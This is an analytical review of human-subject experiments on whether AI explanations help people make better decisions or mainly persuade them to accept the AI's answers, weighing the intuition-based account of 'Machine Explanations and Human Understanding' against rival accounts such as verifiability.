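In the journal abstract of *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, the authors write that they ran the human studies "to validate our theoretical claims", but in the body of the paper they concede that the experiment "doesn't directly validate the theorems". They argue that it strongly supports the converse, that researchers who spell out people's intuitions can begin to predict when explanations will help. The results do show that such researchers can predict when people will accept an AI's answer. That is useful, but an explanation that led people to accept the AI's mistakes would have raised agreement just as well.

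## How the argument fares against other human studies

Many experimenters have used cases with correct answers, so their results can show whether explanations led people to make better decisions or only to agree more with the AI. Chacha Chen and colleagues illustrate their argument with two of these experiments. Explanations helped people repair a model in one, but seemed to do little to help people catch fake reviews in the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the participants knew.

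### Two results the argument tries to reconcile

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and tested it on a flawed classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier got 94.0 percent of posts right, but only 57.3 percent of web pages on the same two subjects, because the posts contained clues, such as their authors' names, that were useless elsewhere. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning looked at ten posts, with ten influential words marked in each, and chose words for the classifier to ignore. The researchers then retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in all, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

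According to Chacha Chen and colleagues, explanations help with debugging because developers already know the correct labels, so learning more about the model also shows them where it goes wrong. The crowd workers needed even less knowledge, since they did not have to label any posts. They only had to recognize that someone's name has nothing to do with religion, which is a relevance intuition.

The fake-review experiment comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine. The model was right 87 percent of the time, while people working alone scored 51.1 percent, no better than guessing. Highlighting the influential words without showing the model's answer improved their accuracy only slightly. The best-performing group, who saw the model's answer and its accuracy,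 scored 74.6 percent, lower than if they had copied the model every time.

People may well have lacked useful intuitions about fake reviews, but the two experiments also measured different things. Ribeiro and colleagues scored a model after people had edited it, while Lai and Tan scored people's own judgments of individual cases. A flaw in the model that recurs across ten posts may be easy to spot and worth fixing, even if spotting it would not help anyone classify the next post.

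"Slightly" also understates how much the explanations helped in the fake-review experiment. The participants had almost no ability to detect fake reviews. Their accuracy was 61.9 percent when they saw only the model's answer, and 72.5 percent when they also saw a heatmap, drawn from the model, that shaded the most influential words.

Persuasion accounts for nearly all of this. Participants who saw the heatmap followed the model's answer 78.7 percent of the time. If they had followed right and wrong answers equally often, they would have scored 71.2 percent (0.787 × 87 percent from the answers they accepted, plus 0.213 × 13 percent from those they rejected). That leaves only about one point for any skill at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants also followed the model more when the researchers highlighted words at random, and even when they were told the model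 was only 50 percent accurate.

This is consistent with Theorem 2, which limits what a perfectly rational person could achieve. Such a person would have accepted every answer and scored 87 percent with or without a heatmap. But real people often trust a good model too little, and an explanation can then improve their decisions without teaching them anything about the task or the model's errors.

### When people and the AI are equally good

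Persuading people to accept an AI's predictions stops helping when the AI is no better than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were favorable, judging whether book reviews were favorable, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, and compared showing explanations with showing only the AI's confidence.

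On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence achieved complementary performance, scoring 89 percent. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88 percent. The other two tasks also showed complementary performance but no significant gain from explanations. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

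The intuition account is consistent with this result, but it would have been equally consistent with a large benefit. Anyone who can read a review has intuitions about which words matter and what they imply, so explanations could have helped. But intuitions help only if they track the model's errors, and there is reason to think they often did not here. Bansal and colleagues describe a book review that opens with praise and ends badly. If the AI calls it favorable and highlights the opening, a reader will find that the highlighted words are relevant and suggest a favorable review, even though the AI's answer is wrong. Someone who had studied the AI's mistakes beforehand might have foreseen the result.

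Despite examples like this, book reviews were an exception overall, since explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. People working alone would have correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned the correct answer after each review, noticed some obvious mistakes and began to rely on the AI less.

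### Listening to people as they decide

Researchers cannot tell from final scores which intuitions people used. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked. The team took its broad meaning of "intuition" from Chacha Chen's paper, which they call the most relevant earlier work, and set out to supply the evidence on real decisions that the paper lacked.

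Half the participants predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then the same cases with an AI's help. For eight cases, they saw feature importance scores from LIME. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, along with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes, so it was right on 10 of the 16.

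| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with AI and feature importance | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Valerie Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to overrule the AI. The first was about the answer itself. For example, one participant ignored the AI's prediction because they knew that truck drivers can earn good money. The second was about features, such as a belief that age should count for more than education. This kind covers what Chacha Chen and colleagues call relevance and mechanism. The third was about the limits of AI, for example that it handles unusual cases badly. This kind does not fit easily into *H*, which includes only knowledge of the task.

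The similar cases worked mainly because they exposed the AI's errors. When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, participants took this as a warning, and in this study it was always wrong about the current case too. According to the published counts for both tasks combined, participants who saw similar cases faced 78 decisions on which the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, and participants answered correctly in 20. In the other 55, they answered correctly in only 14, or 25 percent, barely better than the 21 percent with feature importance when the AI was wrong.

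Some of those 23 cases may have been easier, since participants had already got 15 of them right on their own. But the warning also seems to have led participants to change their answers. When their first answer was wrong, they corrected it in 7 of 8 cases with the warning and in 3 of 32 without it.

A person who knew nothing about income could have used the same warning. If she had chosen the opposite of the AI's prediction whenever it had been wrong about both similar cases, and accepted every other prediction, she would have scored 75 percent on the income decisions in this study. That is higher than the AI, the participants alone and the participants with help. The rule was chosen with hindsight, and the study included an unusual number of AI errors, but the result shows how complementary performance is possible without any intuitions about the task. It does not refute the corollary,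 because the correct answers on the similar cases are information about *f* and *z* that did not come from the model. It is good evidence for the advice to build *f* and *z* into explanations.

Feature importance seems to have done some harm. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer 13 times out of 31 with feature importance, compared with 24 out of 38 with similar cases. Some participants complained that the highlighted words made them think less. Chacha Chen and colleagues describe explanations that activate or expand intuitions, but not explanations that displace them. The study cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations, however, because no group saw the AI's prediction without one. Valerie Chen and colleagues also treat their accuracy figures as exploratory because the sample was small.

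### Building human knowledge into the explanation

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Chacha Chen and Tan also worked on, describes a method for building people's intuitions into the explanation. The researchers asked people which words matter when judging whether a film review is favorable. They trained a second model to predict these judgments, then grayed out the highlighted words that it predicted people would consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "to".

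In the first experiment, 118 participants saw either ordinary explanations or ones tailored to their own judgments, and the tailored ones did not improve accuracy significantly. In the second, with 161 new participants, Lai and colleagues tailored the explanations to the majority judgment of people from the first. When they drew the reviews at random, the tailored explanations raised accuracy from 74.6 to 81.8 percent and reduced the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted from 44.4 to 31.5 percent. But on the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment, accuracy again did not improve significantly, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues blame the fixed set, where two reviews caused a large share of the mistakes. They may be right, but only one of the three comparisons supports the method.

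The method also may not work the way the intuition account describes. A reader with a relevance intuition catches an error by noticing that the model relied on a word like "this", but the method makes that reliance less visible. Lai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. When the AI was wrong, graying out words raised the share of the remaining highlights that supported the correct answer from 35.9 to 43.5 percent. Participants may have been following better highlights without needing to examine the model's reasoning.

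### Verification as a rival explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the mixed record differently. It argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a path through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

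Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer, and there was no complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did not beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In three more, the pair did beat both, but it also did so without explanations. The remaining five are the only clear successes, and in all five people could check the answer. The results fit the argument impressively well, but Fok and Weld already knew them when they decided which explanations counted as checkable. One of the five, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, including Weld, had earlier listed it as showing no complementary performance.

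Fok and Weld agree with Chacha Chen and colleagues that knowledge is necessary, since nobody can check a path without knowing what counts as a valid one, and they describe that group's framework as similar to their own. The two accounts differ on how often intuitions about a model's reasoning are useful. Fok and Weld accept that these intuitions can expose a glaring error, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but observe that in practice such explanations have not produced complementary performance on most tasks. One reason they give is that an AI can be wrong on plausible grounds, like the praise at the start of the book review. The other is that it can be right on bad grounds, and a person who objects to them may then reject a correct answer. The income experiment contained two such items, in which the AI reached the expected prediction by misusing age.

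The accounts differ on Valerie Chen's results. Two similar people's salaries cannot verify a stranger's salary, so a strict reading of Fok and Weld implies that the similar cases should not have produced complementary performance, but they did. Chacha Chen and colleagues' advice about *z* easily explains this. Fok and Weld allow that verification is a matter of degree, so they could reply that the similar cases provided a little of it. But if any evidence that an answer is probably wrong counts as partial verification, their theory becomes much harder to test.

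Another of Fok and Weld's maze examples favors verification. The maze has three exits, and the AI has to name the one with the shortest path from the start. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the path to the chosen exit will not help, because the person still has to find the shortest paths to the other two. They expect that drawing the shortest path to all three will help. The person knows the same things about mazes in both cases, so intuitions alone give no reason to expect a difference. Chacha Chen and colleagues might answer that the extra paths are information about *f*.

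### How much there is to gain

A perfect reasoner could work out the path through a maze from the maze itself, but showing people the path helps because they find searching hard. Guo and colleagues, who proved that explanations add nothing for an ideal agent, use this difference between ideal and human reasoners to design experiments. They first calculate how much better an ideal user of the available information would do than someone who ignored it. They then estimate how much of that gain people already achieve without an explanation, and finally measure what the explanation adds. In an example with hospital records and chest X-rays, the ideal gain was about 25 percent of the score possible without the information. The explanations by themselves accounted for only a small part of that gain, though similar cases accounted for more than LIME or SHAP scores did.

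This suggests that knowledge has two opposite effects. A person needs some knowledge to make sense of an explanation, but the more she can already work out from the case, the less an explanation adds. The second effect may partly explain why good readers gained so little from highlighted words. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* concentrates on the first.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes a related approach, measuring how much a piece of information adds to the decisions that people or AIs already make. It also proposes an explanation method, ILIV-SHAP, that scores information by what it reveals about both the truth and the AI's prediction. This is close to the advice to include *f*, though the method still needs testing in real use.

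Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which came with explanations, and report that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. This average result cannot favor one account over another, because explanations would often fail under all of them.

### Removing prior knowledge on purpose

Most of this evidence concerns *f* and *z*. A recent experiment bears on Theorem 1, which states that explanations can teach people about the model even if they know nothing about the task. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand an AI better when its explanations are more accurate. Earlier researchers had mostly used images, where people can often see the answer for themselves however bad the explanation is. Baer and colleagues instead used artificial line graphs, about which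 nobody had prior knowledge. As a reason to avoid images, they cite Chacha Chen and colleagues as having shown formally that intuitions can affect what people learn from explanations.

An imaginary AI sorted graphs into two classes, and a heatmap marked the part of each graph that it had supposedly used. Different groups among the 200 participants saw heatmaps that overlapped with the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants practiced on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

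People predicted the AI less accurately when the overlap was 70 or 55 percent than when it was 100 percent. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. This supports Theorem 1, because participants could learn about the AI only from the explanations and the practice answers, and those with better explanations learned more. But the theorem shows only that learning is possible, and even with perfect heatmaps only some participants did much better than chance. The others had all the information they needed but could not use it, unlike the rational person assumed in the proofs.

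In the study by Baer and colleagues, some participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. By Chacha Chen and colleagues' definition, these people understood *g*, since their predictions matched the model's. It is doubtful that they understood the AI in any ordinary sense, and they might have mispredicted it on the first graph where their pattern and the real one gave different answers.
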